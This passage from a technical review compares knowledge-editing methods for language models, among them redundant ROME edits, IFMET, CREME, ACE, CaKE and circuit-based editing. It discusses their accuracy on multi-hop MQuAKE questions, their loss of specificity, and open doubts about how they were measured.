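| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers two-hop accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% for first-hop edits and raises it from 3.9% to 10.0% for second-hop edits. This is consistent with the model needing a fact in its lower layers for the first hop and in its upper layers for the second. An editor can't know which hop later questions will use the fact in, so any single layer is a compromise. The unweighted average of the two accuracies is highest at layer 5 (16.1%) and lowest at layer 20 (6.7%).

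For second-hop edits, the number of right answers rose from 14 to 36. The improvement looks larger after accounting for how often the deep edits fail. At layer 20, the model gave the new object for only 28.1% of direct questions. He et al. therefore divide two-hop accuracy by the accuracy on rephrased direct questions. Applied to the figures in the table, this gives 5%, 9%, 17% and 36% for second-hop edits at the four depths, and 31%, 25%, 20% and 10% for first-hop edits. By this measure, a successful layer-20 edit helps the second hop about as much as a layer-5 edit helps the first.

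This correction overstates the accuracy of the deep edits because it assumes that a two-hop answer can be right only if the edit took hold. Some answers are right by luck, and dividing by a small number magnifies their effect. If the 3.9% at layer 5 is all luck, and luck contributes as much at layer 20, then the 36% drops to about 22%. That is still well above the layer-5 figure, but the estimate rests on a few dozen questions.

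It is less clear why a deeper ROME edit helps with these questions. ROME still takes its key from text that ends in "Spain", a word the Barcelona question doesn't contain. Perhaps the last token, where "Spain" peaks at layers 15 to 17 under the logit lens, produces a somewhat similar key by layer 20. Or the deeper edit may be less selective, so that the new object turns up in more answers of every kind. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3% at layer 5 to 65.6% at layer 20, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

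### The same fact in several layers

To cover both kinds of question, He and colleagues wrote the same fact into several layers, a strategy they call Redundant Editing. They ran ROME on each chosen layer separately, starting from the original model each time, then loaded all the edited MLPs into one copy. In the table, accuracy is measured on the two-hop questions, and specificity and fluency are measured on 100 CounterFact cases. Fluency is based on how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in the model's text are, so a low value means the model repeats itself.

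| Layers edited | First-hop edits | Second-hop edits | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% | 620.9 |
| 5, 15 | 27.1% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 603.9 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8% | 515.4 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 16.8% | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% | 289.8 |

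Editing six layers raises the average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, which He and colleagues report as a 96% increase. The whole gain comes from second-hop edits, where accuracy rises from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy on first-hop edits drops by 5 points, to 23.3%, so the single edit at layer 5 is better for questions that start from the edited fact.

He and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. Extra copies make the edit work for more wordings, and they make it more likely that one copy sits where a given chain needs it. The first reason can't account for much of the gain, because accuracy on direct questions about second-hop edits rose only from 79.7% to 91.6%, while two-hop accuracy rose tenfold.

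The position of the copies probably matters, but the model may also have answered many of the two-hop questions correctly without following the chain. After second-hop edits to six layers, GPT-J correctly answered 91.6% of the questions about the edited fact and 50.1% of those about the unedited first fact, down from 74.9% with one layer. Applying the earlier rough estimate for a single edit to these figures gives an expected two-hop accuracy of about 20%. The actual accuracy was 39.8%, nearly twice that, whereas accuracy after the single edit at layer 5 was far below its estimate.

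The CounterFact results suggest that the extra answers may come from edits spreading to similar subjects. With six edited layers, the model preferred the true object for only 17.0% of prompts about similar, unedited subjects, and the new object for the rest. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the model then places most buildings in Spain, it can pass the chained question without recalling the Burj Khalifa, just as fine-tuned models probably passed many of theirs. A useful control would be a chained question about a different building, whose right answer is another country.

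The estimate is rough, and it doesn't support the same conclusion for every combination. With five layers it gives 25%, close to the observed 25.3%, even though specificity is just as low. So part of the gain may be real chaining. The two-hop questions in *MQuAKE* can't distinguish chaining from a general tendency to output the new object, since the new object is the right answer to every question that ends in the edited fact.

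The way He and colleagues combine the edits probably contributes to the damage. ROME computes each edit as if it were the only one, so each is large enough to change the answer to the new object by itself, and all six act on a question about the subject. MEMIT also edits six layers, but it divides one change among them and collects new keys after each step. Redundant Editing does neither, so the upper layers receive different keys from those ROME used to compute their edits. He and colleagues likewise attribute the damage to an overly strong signal for the new fact, which they think suppresses other information in the hidden state.

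The paper's conclusion describes the improvement as achieved "while maintaining language quality", but its measurements contradict this. The abstract more accurately describes a trade against specificity and naturalness. Fluency fell by more than half, and the score for similarity between the words in the model's text and those in reference text about the new object fell from 78.8 to 19.7. The overall language score fell less, from 90.9 to 56.6, because it averages five measures, and two of them (success on the edited prompt and on its paraphrases) stay near 100% however badly the model writes.

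Editing fewer layers does less damage but improves recall much less. Editing layers 5, 10 and 20 raises the average by about 4 points, to 20.2%, and lowers specificity by 25 points. He et al. stopped at six layers because the language measures already showed clear failures. They tested only ROME on GPT-J, with one edited fact per two-hop question, so it remains unclear whether an editor that divides the change across layers 5 to 20 would keep some of the gain with less damage.

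### A second edit from a two-hop prompt

Redundant Editing changes where the new fact is stored, but the key still comes from text that names the subject. Zhang and colleagues changed both. Their method, IFMET (Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer), first makes an ordinary edit for direct questions. It then makes another in deeper layers, using a prompt in which the model has to work out the subject for itself. Both edits use PMET to compute the change. For the edit that moves Spain's capital to Hartford, they look like this in GPT-J:

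| | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The capital city of Spain is | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is |
| Object to produce | Hartford | Hartford |
| Token edited | "Spain" | The final "is" |
| Layers edited | 3 to 8 | 16 to 20 |

The test question is "What is the capital city of the country where Manuel Almunia holds citizenship?" Like the prompt for the second edit, it leads to Spain without naming the country, but from a different starting point.

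The full procedure has five steps:

1. For the subject of each edit, query Wikidata for facts that have this subject as their object. For Spain, one such fact is (Barcelona, country, Spain). Keep only relations that occur in *MQuAKE*, discard facts that the model can't recall, and use at most three facts per relation.
2. With the single-hop prompt, search for the vector that makes the model predict the new object, and write it into the shallow layers.
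3. Join each fact from step 1 to the edited fact, which gives one or more two-hop prompts.
4. Run the search again with the two-hop prompts, now at the last token and on the model that already contains the first edit.
5. Write the result into the deeper layers.

Each search looks for a change δ to the value at the chosen token. It minimises the same two-part loss as ROME, but weights the KL term, which protects old knowledge, by μ and the term for the new object by φ. Zhang and colleagues start with φ = 1 and a μ between 0 and 1. Once the search can't make the new object any more probable, they lower φ to 0.1, so that the remaining steps mostly repair damage to other predictions. The search stops when the KL divergence drops below 0.01, or after 30 steps.

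The new weights Ŵ then have to store the new values without changing the old ones much. With the sampled old keys in the columns of K₀, the new keys in K_E and the new values in V_E, the problem is to minimise

λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

λ(Ŵ − W)K₀K₀ᵀ + (ŴK_E − V_E)K_Eᵀ = 0.

Solving this for Ŵ − W gives MEMIT's formula, with C₀ = λK₀K₀ᵀ. (Zhang and colleagues omit λ from the printed solution, but they set it to 6,000 for GPT-J.) The second edit therefore uses the same mathematics as earlier methods but differs in its inputs. The keys in K_E come from the last token of a two-hop prompt in layers 16 to 20. The model holds and uses the bridge entity at that token in roughly these layers, so the key for the final "is" probably reflects both "Spain" and "capital city". If the Almunia question produces a similar key at its own last token,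 it will trigger the edit.

### Results by position of the edit

Zhang and colleagues tested IFMET on the 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases, applying the edits for one case at a time. They sorted the cases by whether the edits fall early, in the middle or late in the chain. The figures are the share of cases in which GPT-J gave the new answer.

| | All 3,000 cases | Early (1,824) | Middle (390) | Late (786) |
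|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, answering directly | 7.70% | 6.03% | 16.92% | 7.00% |
| PMET, answering directly | 11.17% | 12.13% | 16.09% | 6.52% |
| IFMET, answering directly | 23.04% | 20.24% | 15.28% | 33.38% |
| PMET, with written reasoning | 17.04% | 19.84% | 14.32% | 11.91% |
| IFMET, with written reasoning | 31.01% | 31.69% | 19.49% | 35.15% |

When the model answers directly, accuracy on late edits rises from 6.52% with PMET to 33.38% with IFMET, and the share of old answers falls from 41.85% to 24.25%. GPT-J gave the original answer in 44.27% of these cases before editing, so IFMET gets about three quarters as many right as the unedited model. Having the model write out its reasoning adds less than 2 points to IFMET's accuracy, presumably because the deeper edit already supplies most of what writing the bridge entity would have triggered.

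In the middle group, all three direct-answering figures lie between 15% and 17%, so neither editor does better than the unedited model's lucky answers. In a three-hop chain, the question doesn't name the subject of the middle fact, so the key that triggers the early edit is missing. The deeper edit might be triggered, but it would produce the new object at the last token in layers 16 to 20, and the model would still need to use that object to look up one more fact. IFMET's edit prompts also end at the edited fact, so the search doesn't optimize for continuing from the new object. With only 390 cases the measurement is coarse, but an effect as large as the one for late edits would have been obvious.

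Early edits improve from 12.13% to 20.24%. This is surprising because the deeper edit was designed for later facts, but the way Zhang and colleagues sort the cases may explain it. They count a case with several consecutive edits as early if the first is on the first hop, even if others come later. According to *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains*, the new object of an edited fact is the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases. At most 786 of those can be in the late group, and the middle group excludes edits to the last hop. More than a thousand "early" cases therefore probably include an edit to the final fact, which is where IFMET helps. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the deeper edit helps a model continue from a new bridge entity.

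IFMET's lead over PMET shrinks when many cases are edited together. With 1,000 cases at a time, IFMET scored 18.8% and PMET 11.13%. With all 3,000, IFMET scored 16.07% and PMET 11.7%. Some of the decline occurs because many of the benchmark's cases contradict each other when applied together.

### What each part of IFMET contributes

IFMET differs from a single PMET edit in four ways, and Zhang and colleagues removed these differences one at a time. They used a subset of the benchmark and also built CounterFact-style prompts to measure specificity and success on both the edited prompt and paraphrases. The figures in this table are for GPT-J with one case edited at a time.

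| Version | Chained questions | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.94% | 88.21% | 85.59% | 78.60% |
| Full IFMET | 28.38% | 99.56% | 90.17% | 69.87% |
| Second edit only | 23.14% | 66.59% | 41.48% | 62.61% |
| Second edit with single-hop prompts | 17.69% | 100.00% | 86.24% | 77.71% |
| Second edit not at the last token | 18.12% | 88.21% | 86.24% | 78.60% |
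| Second edit in shallow layers | 15.07% | 99.56% | 86.90% | 70.31% |

In IFMET, the two-hop prompt, the last token and the deeper layers help only in combination. Removing any one of them leaves accuracy on chained questions between 15.07% and 18.12%, close to PMET's 15.94%. The percentages all fit a subset of 458 cases, which would mean that full IFMET answered 130 correctly, PMET 73, and the three reduced versions between 69 and 83. Differences among the low scores could easily be chance, so there is little point in ranking the three components by importance. The gap between those scores and the full method's score is much too large for chance.

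The version with single-hop prompts is the closest to the usual deep edit. It changes layers 16 to 20 at the last token, using prompts such as "The capital city of Spain is". The new object then outranks the old one on every edited prompt, but accuracy on chained questions rises by less than 2 points. He et al. found a similar result when they moved ROME to deeper layers, although they edited at the subject token. In both experiments, the key for the deeper layers came from a prompt that names the subject, and accuracy on chained questions improved only slightly.

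The version that doesn't edit the last token scores exactly the same as PMET on the edited prompts and on specificity. Presumably it puts the second edit at the subject token of the two-hop prompt, "Barcelona" in the example. A direct question about Spain never produces that key, so the second edit should not affect direct questions. The results on chained questions barely change either.

Editing shallow layers with two-hop prompts doesn't help, and scores 15.07%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts need to match the layers where the model recalls the fact during a chain. They don't address the possibility that a shallow edit at the last token is harder to make useful because many later layers can undo it.

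The second edit alone reaches 23.14% on chained questions, so it accounts for more than half of IFMET's gain over PMET. But it works poorly on direct questions, making the new object more likely than the old one on 66.59% of edited prompts and 41.48% of paraphrases. A model that can use a fact in a chain therefore may not give that fact when asked directly.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ablations on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and got similar results. Full IFMET scored 28.38% and PMET 16.38%. IFMET scored 19.43% without two-hop prompts, 15.72% without the last token and 15.28% without deeper layers. The result is not limited to GPT-J, though both models are small and fairly old. In *ACE*, which describes a later method that edits individual neurons, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) credit IFMET's deeper edits with better accuracy but consider the reason they work unexplored.

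### Specificity and editing time

IFMET lowers specificity from 78.60% to 69.87%, a much smaller loss than Redundant Editing's, though the two were measured on different datasets. In the ablations, the loss comes from applying a two-hop prompt at the last token. Specificity is low in the three versions that do this (62.61% to 70.31%) and stays near PMET's level in the two that don't. Depth seems to matter little, since the shallow version loses about as much as the full method.

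A plausible reason is that the key at the end of a two-hop prompt carries less information about the subject and more about the kind of question. In the example, the state at the final "is" has to represent a request for a capital city, while its information about Spain has come through Barcelona. A prompt about another country's capital might produce a fairly similar key and receive part of the change. A single-hop prompt names Spain, which may make its key more distinctive. Nobody has compared these keys directly.

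If this is right, the specificity prompts may understate the loss because they are direct questions about similar subjects. Chained questions, such as one about the capital of the country where Lyon is located, are the most likely to trigger the second edit by mistake. An IFMET-edited model could answer "Hartford" to that question and still pass the late-edit cases in *MQuAKE*, so some of the 33.38% may come from applying the edit too broadly. The modest drop on direct questions suggests that the effect is smaller than for fine-tuning, but confirming this would require a test with chained control questions.

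The second edit also takes time. On GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues measured 5.0 seconds per case for PMET and 9.7 seconds for IFMET, nearly twice as long, although they give the ratio as about 2.5 in the text. On LLaMA 2 the times were 2.0 and 3.4 seconds. These times cover the optimisation and weight updates but apparently not collecting the extra facts, which requires a Wikidata query for every edited subject and a test of whether the model knows each result.

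### Whether the edit prompts overlap with the test questions

IFMET's second edit trains on two-hop prompts, and the benchmark tests it with two-hop questions. If the same first fact appears in both, the test question is little more than a paraphrase of the edit prompt. In the Spain example, the edit prompt would be "The capital city of the country where Manuel Almunia holds citizenship is" and the test would ask the same thing as a question. A high score would then show that the edit still works when the prompt is reworded, but not that the model can use the new fact in chains it hasn't seen.

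The example avoids this because it edits with Barcelona and tests with Almunia, but the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't rule it out. Each supplementary fact must have the edited subject as its object, come from Wikidata, use one of *MQuAKE*'s relations and be a fact that GPT-J could recall. The first fact of a two-hop test question about a second-hop edit meets the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues also write at one point that they built the supplementary set from the benchmark's own triples, which would make overlap more likely.

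How often this happens probably depends on the subject. A huge number of people are citizens of Spain, the query returns at most 50 results, and IFMET keeps no more than three facts per relation, so it would rarely keep one about Almunia. The overlap is more likely for an edit to Dante's citizenship, because the chains that lead to Dante mostly start from his works, and few of those are well known. One of the paper's test prompts is "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of", and the supplementary set could easily contain *Paradiso* too.

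One of their own experiments suggests that exact overlap doesn't explain the whole gain. They had LLaMA 2 write the two-hop prompts itself by filling in the missing name in a sentence, such as one about the country that has a certain person as a national. They used one to five of these prompts per case, without filtering them. Accuracy on chained questions was 26.86%, against 28.38% with Wikidata facts and 16.38% for PMET. The model could still have produced the same entity as the test question by chance, but it was not choosing from the benchmark's triples.

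These prompts still use the benchmark's relations. If the edit prompts include a question about the country where someone holds citizenship, a test question about another citizen is a fairly easy generalisation. A harder test would reach Spain through a relation that none of the edit prompts used. Accuracy on such questions would show whether the second edit stored the new capital for Spain in general, or only for certain ways of referring to Spain.

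An independent reimplementation supports IFMET's advantage over earlier editors but doesn't resolve the overlap. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented IFMET for Llama 3 8B Instruct because IFMET's code was not public, and tested it on two versions of *MQuAKE*'s counterfactual part and on its real-world changes.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, version 2 | Real changes |
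|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.5% | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| IFMET, reimplemented | 23.2% | 36.5% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 27.6% | 24.6% | 66.0% |

IFMET beat MEMIT by a wide margin on all three but beat fine-tuning on only one. Yao and colleagues worked from the published description, so their version may have the same overlap between edit prompts and test questions. They knew of the general risk, and for their own method they built the practice questions around temporary invented properties, such as a country being "colored green", to keep test material out of the training data. Nobody has yet reported IFMET's accuracy after removing every supplementary fact that also appears in the test chain.

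## Editing neurons, attention heads and circuits

IFMET's deeper edit helps only when the prompt, the token and the layers all match how the model follows a chain. A two-hop answer therefore seems to depend on the route information takes through the model as well as on where the model stores the fact. Several research groups have tried to find that route and edit the parts along it.

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the MLPs and the matrices inside each attention head, and an edge joins two nodes when one's output contributes to the other's input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. For the Barcelona question, the circuit might contain the attention heads that carry "Spain" to the last token, the MLPs that turn "Spain" and "capital" into "Madrid", and the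 edges between them. Editing an MLP outside the circuit would not change the answer, nor would an edit whose key the circuit never produces.

### Repairing failed chains through attention

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the parts responsible when an unedited model knows two facts but can't combine them. They tested LLaMA 2 7B and the 3-billion-parameter OpenAlpaca on two-hop questions from *MQuAKE*. Among 200 examples from LLaMA 2, the most common error (36%) was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "France" when the question asked for the head of state of an artist's country. In 12%, the model linked the named subject directly to the last relation. For example, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered Italy instead of England.

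To find the parts involved, they ran each failed question alongside a direct question about its second fact:

1. Run the two-hop prompt, for example one that asks for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin. LLaMA 2 answers France, because Dupin is a fictional French detective.
2. Run a direct prompt about the nationality of Edgar Allan Poe, Dupin's creator, and save the output of every attention layer and MLP.
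3. Overwrite one output in the two-hop run with the saved one, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Attention outputs at the last token, around layers 18 and 19, had the largest effect. The location is approximate because each patch in the reported results covered a window of six layers. It agrees with a separate experiment in which suppressing the bridge entity at the last token lowered the answer's probability at layers 15 to 20 in both models. That range includes the layers Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-J.

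However, the patch doesn't show whether the attention output at the last token of the direct prompt carries information about Poe or the finished answer, "United States". If it carries the answer, the patch bypasses the chain instead of repairing it.

CREME (Correcting Compositional Reasoning via Model Editing) makes the replacement permanent by applying ROME's formula to the attention output matrix instead of the MLP output matrix. The key is the matrix's input at the last token of the two-hop prompt, and the value is its output at the last token of the direct prompt. Both are averaged over versions of the prompt with random text in front. CREME doesn't need gradient descent or the correct answer, but the researcher has to know the bridge entity to write the direct prompt. In the main experiments, CREME edited six neighbouring layers.

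The table gives the share of cases in which the right answer was more probable than the wrong one the model originally gave.

| | LLaMA 2 7B, before | LLaMA 2 7B, after | OpenAlpaca 3B, before | OpenAlpaca 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for the edit | 59.5% | 87.5% | 58.0% | 95.3% |
| Paraphrases | 35.7% | 52.9% | 42.7% | 70.5% |

The gains look smaller when measured by accuracy. LLaMA 2's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on paraphrases and from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that share the first hop but ask for something else, such as the city where Dupin's creator died. The second gain is modest, but it is better evidence that the edit carries information about the bridge entity, because those questions have different answers from the original. Editing layer 19 also worked much better than editing layers 5, 10, 23 or 29, which agrees with the patching result.

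Li and colleagues also applied ROME to OpenAlpaca, using the whole descriptive phrase as the subject of the edit and the right answer as the object. ROME did slightly better than CREME on the edited prompt (98.0% against 95.3%) but worse on paraphrases (62.5% against 70.5%). It also raised the probability of the edit's answer on unrelated questions about four times as much as CREME did.

CREME repairs chains whose facts the model can already recall, so these results don't show that it could make a new fact usable. PMET, an earlier method, leaves attention weights unchanged because editing them lowered specificity. Among the later methods that insert new facts, ACE and CaKE change only MLPs, while MCircKE also changes attention.

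### Neurons that activate other neurons

In *ACE* (Attribution-Controlled Knowledge Editing), Yang and colleagues look for the route at the level of neurons. A neuron here is one column of an MLP's output matrix together with the matching row of its first matrix. If u_k is the row, v_k the column, h the hidden state that enters the MLP and σ the nonlinear function, the MLP's output is

m = Σ c_k v_k, with c_k = σ(u_k · h).

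Each neuron therefore adds its column to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly h activates it.

Yang and colleagues distinguish value neurons, whose columns directly make the answer more probable, from query neurons, whose columns lie along the rows of later neurons and so activate them. A query neuron need not directly make the answer more probable. On this account, the bridge entity in the Barcelona question would act through query neurons, which would activate later value neurons that make "Madrid" more probable.

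They score a value neuron by the change that its vector v makes to the log probability of the answer w:

I(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h).

These probabilities are logit-lens readings. The score of a query neuron is the inner product v · u_k, which measures how strongly v would activate a neuron with row u_k. The score only makes sense if u_k belongs to the neuron being activated, although the paper's wording suggests that it is the query neuron's own row. Summing each layer's neuron scores at the last token gives a ranking of layers.

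In GPT-J, the query scores peaked one or two layers before the value neurons became active. Yang and colleagues then set the top 100 query neurons in each of layers 16 and 18 to zero. Performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% and 61.9% respectively. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17, while the number of other active value neurons fell by only 12 in total. This supports the claim that some neurons drive others, though a comparison with 100 random neurons from the same layers would have made the evidence stronger.

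The claim that the query neurons represent the bridge entity has less support. When Yang and colleagues projected neurons onto the vocabulary, value neurons often favoured relevant words, such as "basketball" in a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan. A query neuron for the same prompt favoured words like "retaliate" and "Himself". The query neuron might still carry the bridge entity in a form that the output matrix can't decode, but the timing and ablation results don't establish this.

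### What ACE edits and how well it works

ACE uses these scores to choose layers, then edits each chosen layer's whole output matrix with PMET, not just the neurons it found. It edits the value layers first.

The paper is also unclear about which layers ACE edits in GPT-J. The main text gives layers 16 to 18 as query layers and 28 to 30 as value layers, but GPT-J has only 28 layers. An appendix instead lists layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. The appendix is probably right, because its total of nine layers matches the number given in another experiment. ACE would then be PMET's usual edit to layers 3 to 8 plus an edit to the last three layers, and it would not edit the layers where removing query neurons did the most damage. For Qwen3-8B, the appendix lists layers 25 to 27 as query layers and 28 to 32 as value layers.

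The table gives accuracy on chained questions from *MQuAKE* for cases with one edited fact, for cases with four, and on average. Yang and colleagues also built a version of ACE on AlphaEdit.

| Method | GPT-J, one edited fact | GPT-J, four edited facts | GPT-J, average | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.51% | 5.06% | 35.04% | 28.79% |
| MEMIT | 64.30% | 8.16% | 38.58% | 18.67% |
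| PMET | 49.26% | 17.01% | 37.01% | 20.78% |
| AlphaEdit | 47.24% | 28.98% | 39.27% | 45.59% |
| ACE with PMET | 45.26% | 43.29% | 46.45% | 58.24% |
| ACE with AlphaEdit | 52.91% | 43.82% | 49.24% | 61.54% |

ACE's headline gains of 9.44 and 37.46 points are over PMET. Against AlphaEdit, the best of the earlier methods on average, ACE with PMET gains 7 points in GPT-J and 13 in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-J, its advantage comes from cases with several edited facts, and it does worse than MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit when a case contains only one.

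These figures don't measure latent recall, because the prompts contained worked examples in which the model writes out each step. Yang and colleagues also kept only questions that the unedited models could nearly always answer (98.42% for GPT-J and 99.17% for Qwen3-8B).

Since each written step is close to a direct question, ACE's better results on direct questions may explain much of its lead. In GPT-J, it succeeded on 91.2% of paraphrased direct questions, compared with 65.8% for PMET. If each of four written steps succeeded 65.8% of the time, independently, PMET would get 19% of the four-edit cases right, close to the 17.01% observed. The same estimate gives ACE 69%, far above the observed 43.29%, so it explains the direction of the difference but not its size. Accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points when Yang and colleagues removed the worked examples, but they describe the prompts without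 examples as chain-of-thought too, so this doesn't test direct answering.

Leaving the three most important query layers unedited lowered average accuracy from 46.45% to 38.78% in GPT-J and from 58.24% to 45.26% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving the two most important value layers unedited lowered it to 33.97% and 34.68%, respectively. Both groups of layers contribute, but editing extra layers could also raise accuracy simply by making direct recall more reliable.

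Yang and colleagues also tried to show that the edit works through the bridge entity. On a prompt about the origin of Tim Duncan's sport, they switched off the edit to the value layers. The importance score at the final token fell from 0.95 to 0.56, while the score at "plays", where the readings favour "basketball", stayed at about 0.98. The test used only one prompt, and an unedited model would also answer "basketball" and "USA", so it is weak evidence on whether a new bridge entity reaches the second hop.

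ACE's specificity in GPT-J (79.2%) is higher than PMET's (74.6%), so the extra edits don't appear to cause more damage to related facts. The main drawback is the time needed to compute the target vectors, which was about 7.4 hours for GPT-J and 7.6 hours for Qwen3-8B on four GPUs. Each update then took about 3 seconds. The vectors can be stored and reused, but a new fact needs a new vector.

### Where a chain breaks and where an edit has to act

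Yao and colleagues, who developed CaKE, studied where the recall chain breaks in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. They describe an intact chain in the same three stages as Biran and colleagues, and add that the middle layers move the second relation to the last token along with the bridge entity.

They tested this by replacing the representation of either the entity or the relation at the last token. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. Replacing the entity succeeded in 85% of cases in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen2.5. Replacing the relation, for example "official currency" with "capital", succeeded in about 55% of cases in both models. The last token therefore contains both the entity and the relation, though the relation is harder to isolate.

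Next they sorted questions whose single facts the models knew into three groups. In the first group, the model answered the chained question correctly. In the second group, it failed but could use the question's second fact in another chain. In the third group, it couldn't use that fact in any chain they tried. The table shows how often Patchscopes could read the bridge entity and the answer.

| Model | What Patchscopes read | Correct | Second fact works in another chain | Second fact works in no chain |
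|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Bridge entity, end of first phrase | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bridge entity, last token | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer, last token | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bridge entity, end of first phrase | 71.2% | 74.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bridge entity, last token | 52.9% | 63.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer, last token | 71.2% | 39.4% | 25.2% |

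When the second fact didn't work in any chain, the bridge entity seldom reached the last token, and in Llama 3 it arrived at layer 21 on average instead of layer 13. Yao and colleagues call this a propagation failure. Copying the state from the end of the first phrase to the last token usually repaired more of these questions than back-patching. When the second fact worked in other chains, the bridge entity did reach the last token, but the answer usually didn't follow. They attribute this to a weak signal, and back-patching helped more. They inferred the signal's strength, since the detection rates measure whether Patchscopes found an entity, not how strongly the state encoded it.

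They then explain the failure of edits by treating each edit as a switch. With k the key that enters the output matrix W,

output = Wk + G(k) δ(k),

where δ is the change made by the edit and G is 1 when the input represents the edited subject and 0 otherwise. (For ROME this is a simplification, because its change grows smoothly with the similarity of the keys.) The switch must turn on at a layer where the chain is using that fact, so early edits should fail on second-hop facts and late edits on first-hop facts, as the timing account also predicts.

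Yao and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing ROME at layer 5 with WISE, which keeps an edited copy of a late layer's weights and uses it when the input resembles one of the edits.

| Model | ROME, first-hop edit | ROME, second-hop edit | WISE, first-hop edit | WISE, second-hop edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.66% | 7.81% | 49.85% | 67.36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.57% | 8.33% | 8.33% | 33.59% |

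All four differences are in the predicted direction, though the one for ROME in Qwen2.5 is only about 2 points. WISE's result in Llama 3 is harder to explain. It got half of the first-hop edits right, three times as many as ROME, yet in a plotted example its new answer rose sharply only at layer 29 of 32. If a change that late couldn't reach the second hop, the score should have been near chance, so the position of the edit can't be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues don't discuss this.

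CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) trains the model to use the new fact at several points in a chain. Its training data combines plain statements of the fact with two kinds of generated question. The first kind makes the model recall the fact late in the chain, for example by describing three people in different coloured clothes and asking for the citizenship of the person in green. The second makes the model continue from the new object, for example by asking on which page of an imaginary book a person's country appears. CaKE trains LoRA components in the MLPs of every layer. Generating the questions for the whole benchmark cost about 20 dollars.

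The next table compares CaKE with LoRA trained on the plain facts. Both are tested on two counterfactual versions of *MQuAKE* and on its set of real changes. The table includes Llama 3 70B, a larger model than most editing studies use.

| Model | Training | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, version 2 | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain facts | 27.6% | 24.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CaKE | 57.3% | 57.1% | 81.4% |
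| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain facts | 24.9% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CaKE | 61.4% | 63.05% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain facts | 53.2% | 50.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | CaKE | 65.4% | 63.3% | 94.6% |

CaKE roughly doubles accuracy on the counterfactual sets in the smaller models. Plain training does much better in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, and CaKE adds 12 to 13 points there. Larger models may need less training with a new fact before they can use it in a chain of reasoning, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

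CaKE also scores much higher than the unedited models do on their original facts. Llama 3 8B answered 27.0% of the counterfactual set correctly before editing and 57.3% after. The practice questions may have improved its chaining in general, or the model may have started giving the new object too readily. Yao and colleagues checked for side effects with four general tests, including one on school mathematics, and no score fell by more than about a point. But these tests wouldn't show whether a model that has learned a new capital for Spain now also gives that city as the capital of France. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also found that CaKE gains little when the new object serves only as a bridge.

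### Confining the update to a circuit

Zhao and colleagues object that CaKE relies on training data to realign the model without identifying which parts need to change. Their method, MCircKE (Mechanistic Circuit-based Knowledge Editing), maps a circuit for the chain and then trains only the matrices in that circuit.

To map the circuit they use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates what would happen to the prediction if a researcher patched each edge separately, without running thousands of patches. The procedure takes two prompts that differ only in the subject, such as a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the same question about Lionel Messi's. If x_clean and x_corrupt are the values that pass along edge e in the two runs, and L is the loss on the model's prediction, the score is

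φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_e,

where the sum runs over m inputs spaced evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Zhao and colleagues use m = 5.

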